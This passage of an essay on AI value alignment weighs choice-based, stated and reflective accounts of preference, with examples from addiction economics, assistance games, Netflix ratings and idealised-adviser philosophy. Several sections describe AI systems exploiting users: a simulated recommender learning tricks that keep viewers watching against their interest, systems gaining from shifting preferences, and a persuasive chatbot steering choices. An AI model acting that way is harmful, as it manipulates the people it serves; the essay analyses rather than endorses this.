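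Their standard of rationality is also weak, as they acknowledge. It allows any discount rate, so a person who completely ignores next year can still count as rational. Their addicts may be miserable, since people often turn to a drug after a divorce or a death, but in the model they would be more miserable without it. They assume this about anyone who keeps smoking, and none of their evidence measures it.

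### Opportunity without consistent preferences

Becker and Murphy's argument requires people to be consistent, and they often are not. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. The British economist Robert Sugden accepts such findings but still defends free choice.

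In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by whether each person can satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on at the time, even if they differ from last week's. He argues that consumer sovereignty never meant having an observer add up everyone's satisfaction or decide how much weight each person's wishes deserve. Godden, reviewing Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, reports that Sugden holds that each citizen can regard more opportunity for herself as better than less.

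Sugden introduced the idea in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), which models an economy where rational traders compete to make money from irrational consumers. In equilibrium, the economy meets his criterion. Roughly, if somebody would pay £3 for a thing that costs £2 to supply, a trader will offer it, and competition will bring the price down. The buyer's reasons make no difference, so by Sugden's criterion a market is working properly even when it sells a candy bar to someone who responds to sweetness the way a gull chick responds to a painted rod.

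One objection is that people also want protection from their own later choices. Sugden's ideal is a "responsible agent", who treats her future preferences as her own even if she would not now choose to have them. He admits that some people want outside limits, for instance on addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for such people. But he thinks these cases are exceptional and that his critics give them too much attention. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his proposal a step in the right direction but says it still draws too little on psychology.

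Sugden's case for leaving options open supports a shop that stocks everything, or a search engine that finds what its user asks for. It gives only limited support to AI systems that learn a user's preferences and act on them, because when a system predicts what she will pick and then picks it for her, she no longer chooses from the full range.

### Behaviour as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning originally assumed that behaviour was optimal, which came close to equating preference with choice. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests picking the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives an answer, but the researchers adopted it themselves rather than inferring it from what the person did.

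Stuart Russell, one of its two authors, later proposed something weaker in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which sets out three principles for designing AI. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A system that treats choices as evidence of preferences can allow for choices that mislead. Suppose an assistant that orders Ana's groceries treats two hypotheses as equally likely: that she wants sweets in the house, and that she would rather not have them but gives in when she sees them on the screen. Its designers estimate that she would add sweets to her basket 90% of the time if the first is true and 60% if the second is. She adds some, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30),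 or 60%. She then asks the assistant to stop showing her sweets. The designers put the chance of that request at 5% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, so the probability that she wants sweets falls to 13%, whereas a system that equated preference with choice would have kept ordering them.

Russell calls interactions of this kind assistance games. In the basic version, the person knows the goal and the machine has to work it out while helping her. Researchers have extended the framework to people who make mistakes and to people who do not know their own preferences. Every version needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to preference, such as the 60% in Ana's case. It is disputed whether behaviour alone could ever supply that assumption.

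Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it sees a 60% chance of a plan being worth 10 to Ana and a 40% chance of it being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the machine waits for her decision and she stops the plan only if it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average. A supernormal stimulus weakens this safeguard. If Ana finds the plan irresistible even when it is bad, she will let it go ahead, and waiting is again worth only 2.

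Russell warns that social media algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to make people's clicking more predictable instead of simply adjusting to their tastes. He also lists as an unsolved problem how to ensure that machines have no incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Objections to treating every click as a preference therefore leave most of his proposal unaffected.

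### How defenders answer the gull chick

One answer is that people learn, as many smokers did after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. But they learned from medical research into who became ill. An algorithm trained only on cigarette sales from the 1950s could not have detected the harm. The episode supports respecting people's choices once they have good information, but it also shows that the information may have to come from outside those choices.

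People also choose limits on themselves. They enrol in courses to stop smoking or join Alcoholics Anonymous, and a learner that records these choices along with the smoking and drinking will have a fuller picture. Defenders disagree about what such choices mean. For Becker and Murphy, a smoker who tries one clinic after another is looking for an easier way to carry out a consistent plan, and saying "I want to quit but can't" is like saying "I want to marry but can't". Other economists see a conflict between two sides of a person. Sugden points out that a competitive market will sell both the limit and the means of escaping it. If someone pays for a website blocker on Sunday and for a way round it on Monday, a record of both choices does not show which one a machine should help with.

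A third reply is that people form habits knowingly. This is plausible for a jogger or an adult who takes up coffee, but harder to believe of a teenager who starts smoking, since Becker and Murphy's model requires her to foresee how smoking will change what she enjoys. There is some biological support for the reply. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, specify conditions under which forming a habit is optimal and find that research on opiates in mammals supports several of Becker and Murphy's assumptions. But that research also supports the importance of cues, and a capacity for habit that served an animal well among natural foods could still be exploited when the reward is an opiate.

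Defenders can also say that people never had biological fitness as their goal. A couple who use contraception have fewer children than they could, but that doesn't mean they have made a mistake. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people always choose well by their own standards, because they can fall short of goals that have nothing to do with offspring.

### Gabriel's objections

Gabriel's first objection is that people choose things that harm them. He mentions ignorance, addiction, a wish to hurt oneself, and severe hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Such a person might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take £100 today over £110 tomorrow.

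Better information removes some of the ignorance. Becker and Murphy's reply about addiction assumes a constant discount rate, so the smoker in their model never reverses her preference in this way. Sugden can accept the reversal because he lets her act on whichever preference she has at the time. That gives a lot of power to whoever decides when and how an option appears. For example, a shop that puts sweets by the till hasn't reduced anyone's opportunities, but it may be offering the sweets when customers are least able to resist them.

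A second problem is that choices are reliable evidence only about situations people have actually faced. Gabriel gives the example of emergencies. Few people have ever chosen between a risky operation and a slow decline, so a hospital's AI system can learn very little from their shopping about which they would prefer. Russell's answer would be caution, since an uncertain machine generally avoids changing things whose value to people it does not know. That is sensible for a machine working in a kitchen, but it may not help an unconscious patient who needs a decision within minutes. New products raise the same problem. People's past choices are weak evidence of how they will respond to an exaggerated stimulus they have never been offered, and they may already have formed a habit by the time the data exist.

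Gabriel's deepest objection is that it is unclear why a machine ought to act on people's choices at all. Facts about behaviour do not settle what is good for people or right for others. Some people want to control their neighbours' private lives, or to see others fail. People with few opportunities may also learn to want less, so a system that learned from the purchases of someone who had always been poor might infer that she was content with very little.

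Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare cannot meet this objection, because it gives no reason to care about welfare in that sense. Sugden can answer it better by saying that the poor woman should have more options whatever her purchases suggest, and that she is entitled to choose among them because it is her life. Russell says malicious preferences are among the problems his approach has not yet solved.

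But Sugden's reply rests on the person's right to decide, not on her purchases being an especially accurate guide to what she wants. If she has that right, she can exercise it not only by choosing but also by speaking, as Ana did when she asked her assistant to stop showing her sweets.

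## The case for asking people what they want

Ana's shopping suggested that she wanted sweets in the house, but one sentence from her made this seem unlikely. People's aims, regrets and limits often don't show in their behaviour. Someone who regrets an hour of videos leaves the same viewing record as someone who enjoyed every minute, and we can tell them apart only by asking.

An interviewer can also choose to ask when the cue is absent. A gull chick has to see the red rod before anyone can measure its response, but a person can answer a question about sweets after lunch, with no sweets in sight. In the earlier notation, a choice made in front of the cue rises with c, the strength of the cue, while an answer given away from the cue may follow b, the benefit, more closely.

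Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that AI systems should learn people's values directly, because a system that works backwards from behaviour also learns how to exploit people. They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each video has some features that a user may enjoy, such as its genre, and some that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Δ_R is the distance between the video and what the user enjoys, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. She watches to the end with probability

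e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and the video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, where zero is the value of doing something else. If Δ_R² is 0.05 and Δ_p² is 0.5, the video is worth 5 and she has a 58% chance of finishing it. If Δ_R² is 0.2 and Δ_p² is 0.05, it is worth −10 and she has a 78% chance of finishing it. In the simulation, a recommender that knew everything about its users and maximised completed views succeeded 77% of the time and left them at about −2.4 on average. A recommender that always picked the video closest to their preferences succeeded only 46% of the time but left them at about +3.

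The model assumes that tricks are worth nothing to viewers, so it is not evidence about real viewers. It also included a recommender that started out knowing viewers' preferences but still optimized for completed views. It did less harm than the others at first, but the harm grew as it learned which tricks worked. Asking people what they want achieves little if a system uses the answers only to predict what they will watch.

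### Four kinds of statement

A rating given after use is evidence of how someone judges a thing she has tried. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, examined more than two million interactions on a commercial platform whose users had rated their satisfaction from one to five. Users who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but those who finished the same share often gave very different ratings. Platforms also ask about more than single items. *Bonsai* (2025) contrasts asking whether one item was worth the user's time with asking whether she is getting too many clickbait videos that day. The broader question can reveal a problem with the mix of items that no single rating would show.

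Surveying people about their goals gives evidence of the standards they want to apply across many cases. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the order of their engagement-based feeds. Their goals clearly included something that the engagement ranking didn't reflect. The lack of correlation doesn't show that the new order was better, since a random order would also be uncorrelated with the old one.

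An instruction is evidence of what someone wants done in the situations she has in mind when she gives it. Misreading a survey is a mistake about users, but an instruction is also a request, so a company that ignores it overrules the person who gave it.

A limit that someone sets in advance is evidence of what they expect to do later and would like to prevent. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an Instagram system that lets users declare interests or suppress them. A suppressed interest can reappear through similar posts. In a live test, also demoting those similar posts made suppressed interests reappear 24% less often after 28 days than using the existing filter alone. This result does not show whether users were glad of the limit.

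### An experiment on ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of recommending what people would ideally like to read. First, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. They rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later, how much they "actually" wanted to read it, and how much they would "ideally" want to. The team then trained models to predict people's actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from their answers about reading and saving the other 42.

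In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered the reading and saving questions for the 42 posts. Each then received one of the ten remaining articles, either the one with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Participants judged the recommendation and said whether they would rather read that article or a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article, so that the later answers would not come only from people who had chosen it.

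Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to pick an article about a paternity scandal.

| Measure | Actual | Ideal | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
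| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | n/a |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | +0.25 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |
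| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |

The answers are on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows. The final column is a rough conversion from the published test statistics, assuming two groups of equal size.

People clicked less on the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. Both models aimed at survey answers, because people also reported their "actual" preferences, so this result doesn't show that statements are a better guide than behaviour. The comparison was also uneven. Among the people in the first study for whom the two models' picks would have differed, the ideal model's pick scored nearly 15 points out of 100 higher on ideal preference, while the actual model's pick scored only 4 points higher on actual preference.

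Participants also reported the benefits themselves, minutes after reading a single article. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance will probably say that it was good for her. Willingness to use the service again, the measure closest to a future choice, hardly changed. The experiment does show that what people click and enjoy can differ from what they endorse, and that a fairly simple model can be used to target either.

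Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from less reliable sources. When these participants arranged a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. They may have rated their feed more highly because they had made it themselves. The researchers also excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so we cannot use the study to estimate how common the gap is.

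### Netflix and the stars

Netflix asked members to rate films but came to rely more on records of what they did. When it sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film, and the company ran a public competition to predict ratings more accurately. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that streaming let the company record what people watched, when and on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. Netflix found that these records led to better recommendations than predicted star ratings alone.

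In 2017, Variety reported that Netflix members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, a vice-president at the company, concluded that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". Netflix then replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, which brought in 200% more ratings in tests.

When Netflix replaced stars with thumbs, it still asked members for their opinion, but it changed the question. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, the stars confused members because on shopping and review sites they contribute to a public average. Business Insider's *Netflix will kill its 5-star rating system in favor of 'thumbs-up, thumbs-down'* gives the example of someone who enjoys a bad film but gives it two stars because it isn't "good", which the system treats as a sign that she hated it. Quartz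 adds that some members rated titles they aspired to watch higher than those they actually watched, and that thumbs matched their viewing better. People could use stars to rate how good a film was, how much they enjoyed it or how much they wanted more like it, and these are different questions.

The Netflix case is good evidence that viewing records predict viewing better than star ratings do, but much weaker evidence that they show what is good for viewers. The company judged its methods mainly by hours watched and cancellations, which is like rating surfaces by how many mayflies they attract. Viewing time can also differ from what people value, since someone may watch a harrowing documentary once and value it for years, but put on a sitcom every night while cooking.

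Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defend their measures by arguing that members pay every month and can easily cancel, so keeping them should roughly mean giving them something they value. Cancelling is a more considered choice than clicking. But few members cancel in any month, and many of those who leave do so because a payment failed. If half the members in a test stayed, the company would need about two million people in each group to detect a change in retention of 0.1 percentage points. It therefore relied heavily on viewing time, which rises and falls with retention.

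Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give another example that counts more clearly against asking. Customers ask for as much choice as possible, but a few appealing options, simply presented, work better. People may know what they want from an evening but be poor judges of which screen design will provide it.

Netflix has since moved partly back towards using what members say they like. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn that chasing clicks too hard can promote clickbait. They describe a reward that combines plays, completed shows and thumbs ratings, with a model that predicts the ratings members haven't given. Retention remains the company's main goal. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which covers an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users, still presents its main results in terms of plays, engagement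 and reliance on recommendations.

### How statements mislead

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it has no consequences for the speaker. The obvious remedy is to add some. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The agent's choices could determine a cash bonus, so participants had a financial reason to write carefully. They then made 13 new choices themselves. An agent given a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent given only the person's instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were as useful for prediction as the instructions.

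That is a small advantage for choices, and the test favoured them because it counted each person's later choices as the right answers. The gap also closed when an AI wrote the instructions. Ellis and Huang conclude that words can convey the information but people struggle to find the right ones. Instructions worked better than choices for about a quarter of the participants, but when participants had to pick one of the two agents, they did not reliably pick the better one.

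People may also give answers that make them look good, or that they think the researcher wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which reports an audit comparing Twitter's engagement-based feed with users' stated preferences, cites this as one reason economists tend to trust choices more than answers. Kim and colleagues used an invented person partly so that participants wouldn't have to defend their own habits, though people may be stricter on someone else's behalf. Politeness probably doesn't explain the Netflix ratings, since a member watching alone had little reason to impress the company. Her five stars for a documentary may express a sincere aspiration, even if they don't reliably predict what she will watch tonight.

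People have more trouble saying what they want when they have never encountered the options. *Beyond expert users* (2026) points out that first-time buyers rarely know which features will matter to them until they look at real products. A designer can show people the options before asking, but real options bring back the cue, and much of the appeal of asking was avoiding it. A rating after use is a reasonable compromise, because by then the person knows what the thing is like and its pull has often weakened.

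Most people don't answer surveys. On the platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, about 2% of users responded to one, and only one interaction in thousands came with a rating. The team trained a model to predict how each user would have rated everything else she had watched. They then multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted chance that she was satisfied, and set the reward to zero if that chance was below 75%. Suppose one video gets 20 minutes of viewing and has a 60% chance of satisfaction, while a second gets 10 minutes and has a 90% chance. Multiplying alone gives scores of 12 and 9, which favors the first video, but the cut-off reduces its score to zero, so the second ranks higher.

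In a live test lasting more than a month, five-star responses rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star responses fell by 1.89%. Users also dismissed 3% fewer items, although the team had not trained the system on dismissals. The gains are small, but the team had changed only one of several components that propose videos. But prediction cannot fully make up for missing answers. The researchers suspect that people mostly respond about things they loved, which would leave the model with less data on what disappoints them.

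Raters can also respond to surface cues in what they are judging. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same question, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for a measure of relevance and 1.9 for lists and headings. People also thought longer answers were more factual. Longer answers may deserve some of this credit because they can contain more facts, but raters' well-known preference for answers that agree with them is harder to justify.

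Asking those raters about their general priorities did little to explain which features they rewarded. People who cared more about a quality, such as factuality or creativity, did not on average give more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. Their priorities were still related to their ratings, because they gave higher scores to chatbots that other people considered strong on that quality. Specific requests were more useful, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they rated later ones. The best way to deal with surface cues such as length is therefore to ask people about them directly, because a developer can learn more from a request like "keep it short" than from "be helpful".

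Even clear and sincere statements can conflict. At noon Ana may ask for no sweets, and at midnight she may ask for chocolate. Always following her latest instruction would prevent her from setting herself a limit, but always enforcing the earlier limit would prevent her from changing her mind. Asking her again will resolve the conflict only if there is some reason to trust the state she is in when she answers.

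## The case for what people would want on reflection

Ana asked for no sweets at noon and for chocolate at midnight, when she was in a different state. Anyone who aims at reflective preferences has to say which state counts and why. Philosophers and economists have given several answers, which lead to different conclusions even in an ordinary case. Suppose Nadia opens a video app at eleven, meaning to watch for ten minutes. At half past midnight she is still scrolling and wishing she weren't, and she knows she has to get up at six.

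### Five accounts of what Nadia wants

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. Some second-order desires are also second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire move you to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients has a second-order desire but no such volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Nadia wants to scroll and wants to sleep, and she wants to act on the desire to sleep. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him.

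Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who has the same cravings but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and he classed all non-human animals as wantons. Unlike a gull chick, which has no opinion about whether it should want the rod, Nadia has her own standard for judging her desires. However, Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than welfare, and he didn't question where second-order desires come from. If Nadia's parents taught her that rest is laziness, for example, she might wish she didn't want to rest.

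Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it survives after the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Nadia would picture the alarm, the headache and how little she remembers of last night's videos. Her urge to scroll would be irrational if it faded, but if it survived, Brandt would have no grounds for calling it a mistake, however much she disliked it.

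The economist John Harsanyi contrasted the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nadia already has the facts, so in her case the state of mind matters most. Hers isn't suited to rational choice at midnight, but it may be at breakfast on Saturday.

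Making someone better informed and more rational also changes what she needs. An ideal version of Nadia, "Nadia+", has no trouble putting the phone down, so she has no use for a lock that closes the app at eleven. Treating what Nadia+ wants for herself as Nadia's good would imply that Nadia doesn't need the lock either, a mistake philosophers call the conditional fallacy. Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids it by treating the ideal self as an adviser. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton asks the adviser "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual circumstances. Nadia+ knows how Nadia behaves at midnight, so she would want Nadia to want the lock. Railton calls such wants objective interests. They rest on natural facts rather than on anyone's opinion, as Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information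 Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, so Nadia could be wrong about hers even at breakfast.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Similarly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

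In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggests a possible method. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. Someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, then chooses the water. This step doesn't help Nadia, whose beliefs are already true. For her, the AI also needs to consider what she would want if she were the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who plans to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. The plan would horrify Fred if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of what Fred really wants.

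### Why the view seems made for supernormal stimuli

Someone who learns that a cue no longer comes with its benefit has lost a reason to follow it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Alfred doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. It gives the cues of a happy puppy but feels nothing, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he found out.

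More often the pull fades only in part. Suppose the pull of an option is

w × c + (1 − w) × b

where c and b are the cue and the benefit, as before, and w is the share of the person's response that depends on the cue. The best fruit in the earlier example scored 3 for both sweetness and food value, so its pull is 3 whatever w is. The manufactured sweet scored 8 and 1, so with w at 0.5 its pull is 4.5, and people pick it. If understanding the trick lowers w to 0.2, its pull drops to 2.4, and they pick the fruit. The switch comes when w falls below 2/7, or about 0.29, so reflection can correct the choice without removing the craving. But if the manufacturer raises the sweetness to 15, w has to fall below 1/7. A more exaggerated stimulus takes more reflection to overcome.

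Some responses hardly change with understanding, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Nadia's urge to scroll may be like this. Frankfurt and Railton can still count it as a mistake, because they ask what she would want to want, but Brandt can do so only if the urge itself would fade. Vivid information can also remove desires that do people good. For example, someone who watched enough film of operations might refuse surgery she needs.

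Requiring the ideal self to be "informed" creates a harder problem. Reading about an experience is a poor substitute for having it, so many philosophers require the ideal self to know what each option is like from the inside. But knowing a supernormal stimulus from the inside includes feeling its pull. Carlsmith describes machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them often come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward. An ideal self that has used the machine will therefore recommend it, while one that hasn't will lack the information that users of the machine consider most important.

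Yudkowsky says in his comment that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge possible experiences by his current values. This approach avoids endorsing heroin, or any other stimulus whose main effect is to make people want more of it. But it also shields current values from experiences that ought to change them. A man who has never cared for children may be right to trust the view he would have after raising one.

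### Whether the informed self has authority

Connie Rosati, an American philosopher, doubts that an ideal adviser would have any authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel empathy to understand how this hurts them. If she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, and Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Likewise, a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

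Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Some lives develop sensibilities that others stifle, so an adviser who fully appreciated both kinds of life would have to change personality between them. Rosati suspects that no single person would remain to prefer one life to the other. David Sobel made a related argument in 1994, which the writer Gwern summarises in *Against utilitarianism*. An adviser who lives through every possible life carries memories from one into the next, so the later lives don't feel as they would to the actual person. An adviser who forgets each life before starting the next avoids this problem, but may reach conflicting verdicts.

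Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments apply only to accounts requiring the adviser to know everything. They might not apply to an adviser who knew everything the person herself was capable of knowing. Gwern would drop the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake, since no moral system could meet it. Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, addresses Rosati's objection that these accounts tie people to their current motivations, even when their ideals conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu counts the ideals among the motivations. If Nadia would like to be someone who reads before bed, her adviser can appeal to that wish.

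These replies are good enough for Nadia's case, because her adviser only has to know how she will feel tomorrow. They are weaker for choices between whole ways of life. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he cannot explain to the original Carlsmith, who would prefer happy puppies. It is hard to see why the enhanced Carlsmith would be right about what is valuable for the original.

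The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that wanting things makes them good should improve people's wants at all. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends idealised desires by replying that information shows people what an option is really like. Ice cream tasters cleanse their palates between flavours so that they judge the ice cream rather than a lingering taste such as toothpaste, and they can do this without knowing in advance which flavour should win.

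Sobel's answer justifies giving Nadia information, but it does less to justify consulting her when she is calm. A taster learns more about ice cream with a clean palate, but Nadia may learn less about the videos in a calm mood, because they could be most enjoyable when she is tired. We need some further reason to prefer her judgement at breakfast, such as her own wish to live by it.

### No consistent agent underneath

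The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden deny that people have an inner agent with consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by psychological errors. Behavioural economists often assume such an agent, and if it existed, removing the errors would reveal the person's true preferences. But suppose Nadia watches a cookery video when it comes first in her feed and a football video when that comes first. Even if all her false beliefs and lapses of attention were corrected, she might still have no ranking of the two.

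Carlsmith reaches a similar view by comparing people with an imaginary robot that maximises paperclips. The robot's goal sits in a "utility function slot", where an engineer could read it, and the robot could become far cleverer without the goal changing. People have no such slot, so reflection partly creates the preferences it seems to uncover. This counts heavily against Harsanyi calling such preferences "true", and against any developer who says a model has recovered what users really want. It matters less for Nadia's wish to stop at eleven, because she already has that wish.

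If reflection creates preferences, its starting point and order matter. Suppose Nadia reads an essay on wasted time and decides that scrolling is a vice. When she then reads an essay in praise of idleness, she dismisses it as an excuse. Had she read the same essays in the opposite order, she might have decided that scrolling was a fair way to rest and found the essay on wasted time joyless. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

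Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of what people want may lead to different end points. "Spread" is his term for how unpredictable the result of reflection is, and "distance" is his term for how hard that result would be to explain to the person now. Where the spread is wide, the AI should leave options open. He also wants distant reflective selves to have much more power to forbid than to command. If humanity's future selves are likely to value cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today, that is no reason to fill people's lives with it, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. This rule limits the damage from a bad extrapolation but doesn't determine which extrapolation is right.

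A persuasive system can exploit the same weakness by choosing which facts people see and in what order, and some systems gain from shifting people's preferences. Carlsmith considers testing for manipulation by asking whether the persuasion would have worked whatever conclusion it supported. If a chatbot could talk Nadia into either more scrolling or less, its success is little evidence of which is better for her. But the test wrongly counts some innocent influences as manipulation, since people grow attached to whatever town they are brought up in, and it misses harmful messages that work because of their content. In practice it may be easier to look at the persuader's incentives. A company that earns money from each minute of viewing is a poor choice to guide Nadia's reflection on how much to watch.

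### If evolution shaped reflection too

Natural selection shaped both people's cravings and the values they use to judge them, so dismissing a craving because it evolved for an environment that no longer exists may also cast doubt on those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what follows for AI. They start with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it. Evolutionary debunkers compare evolution to the pill, on the grounds that selection rewarded reproduction rather than knowledge of what is truly valuable.

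Some of these arguments are local, aimed at particular values such as revenge or favouring one's own species. Others are global, such as the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that selection shaped people's values so heavily that it would be extraordinary if they matched moral truths that exist independently of what anyone thinks. Dale and Saad don't endorse any particular argument and regard the global ones as the least plausible. But they show that appealing to reflective preferences doesn't protect moral beliefs from such arguments. If someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong but would abandon this belief if she understood its evolutionary origins, those origins are evidence against the belief, even on a theory that bases morality on people's own reflective attitudes.

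Global arguments, which apply to all values, don't help the defender of cravings, because they undermine the appeal of chocolate as much as the value of health. Local arguments do threaten the case for reflective values, since they can discredit a reflective value without discrediting the craving it opposes. For example, Nadia's shame about resting might come from an old need to look useful to the group, while her wish to lie down comes from being tired.

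Reflective values still have the advantage that the person can examine them. After learning the origins of both, Nadia can lose respect for her taste for gossip videos and keep her love for her friends. A craving usually persists whatever she learns about it. However, she can only judge one evolved value by others, so this examination shows that her values fit together, not that they are correct. That modest advantage may be enough for someone who wants an AI to serve Nadia rather than discover moral truths.

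*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, argues that coherent extrapolated volition is too flimsy and has no widely accepted replacement, and it proposes drawing on evolution instead. The aim is a scientific account of why people value what they do, including a "theory of errors" for people living outside the conditions they evolved for. Such a theory could flag the manufactured sweet as suspicious, but it would also flag contraception unless somebody added that people may have goals of their own.

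Dale and Saad think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a wrong change could make a safe system dangerous, while the right one would not make a dangerous system safe. For example, an AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals because it stems from tribalism might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when most or all of them agree. Their proposal relies on waiting being safer than acting. That is a reasonable assumption for a system that could reshape the world, but it is less obvious for a video feed, where a parliament that can't agree leaves Nadia with the ranking she already has.

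### What a system could measure

Gabriel points out that a designer who aims at informed preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people show, so the data alone can't determine the result. He adds that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including harming themselves or others, and that an AI may need further limits.

An app could measure parts of the filter. It could ask Nadia whether she wishes she wanted to scroll less, which is Frankfurt's question and close to the "ideal" ratings that Khambatta and colleagues collected. It could ask at breakfast as well as at midnight, much as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would set aside choices made under suspect conditions. It could show her how long she watched and how little she slept last week, then see whether her answer changes. For Railton's version, it could ask what she would advise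 someone with her habits to do about their phone at eleven at night.

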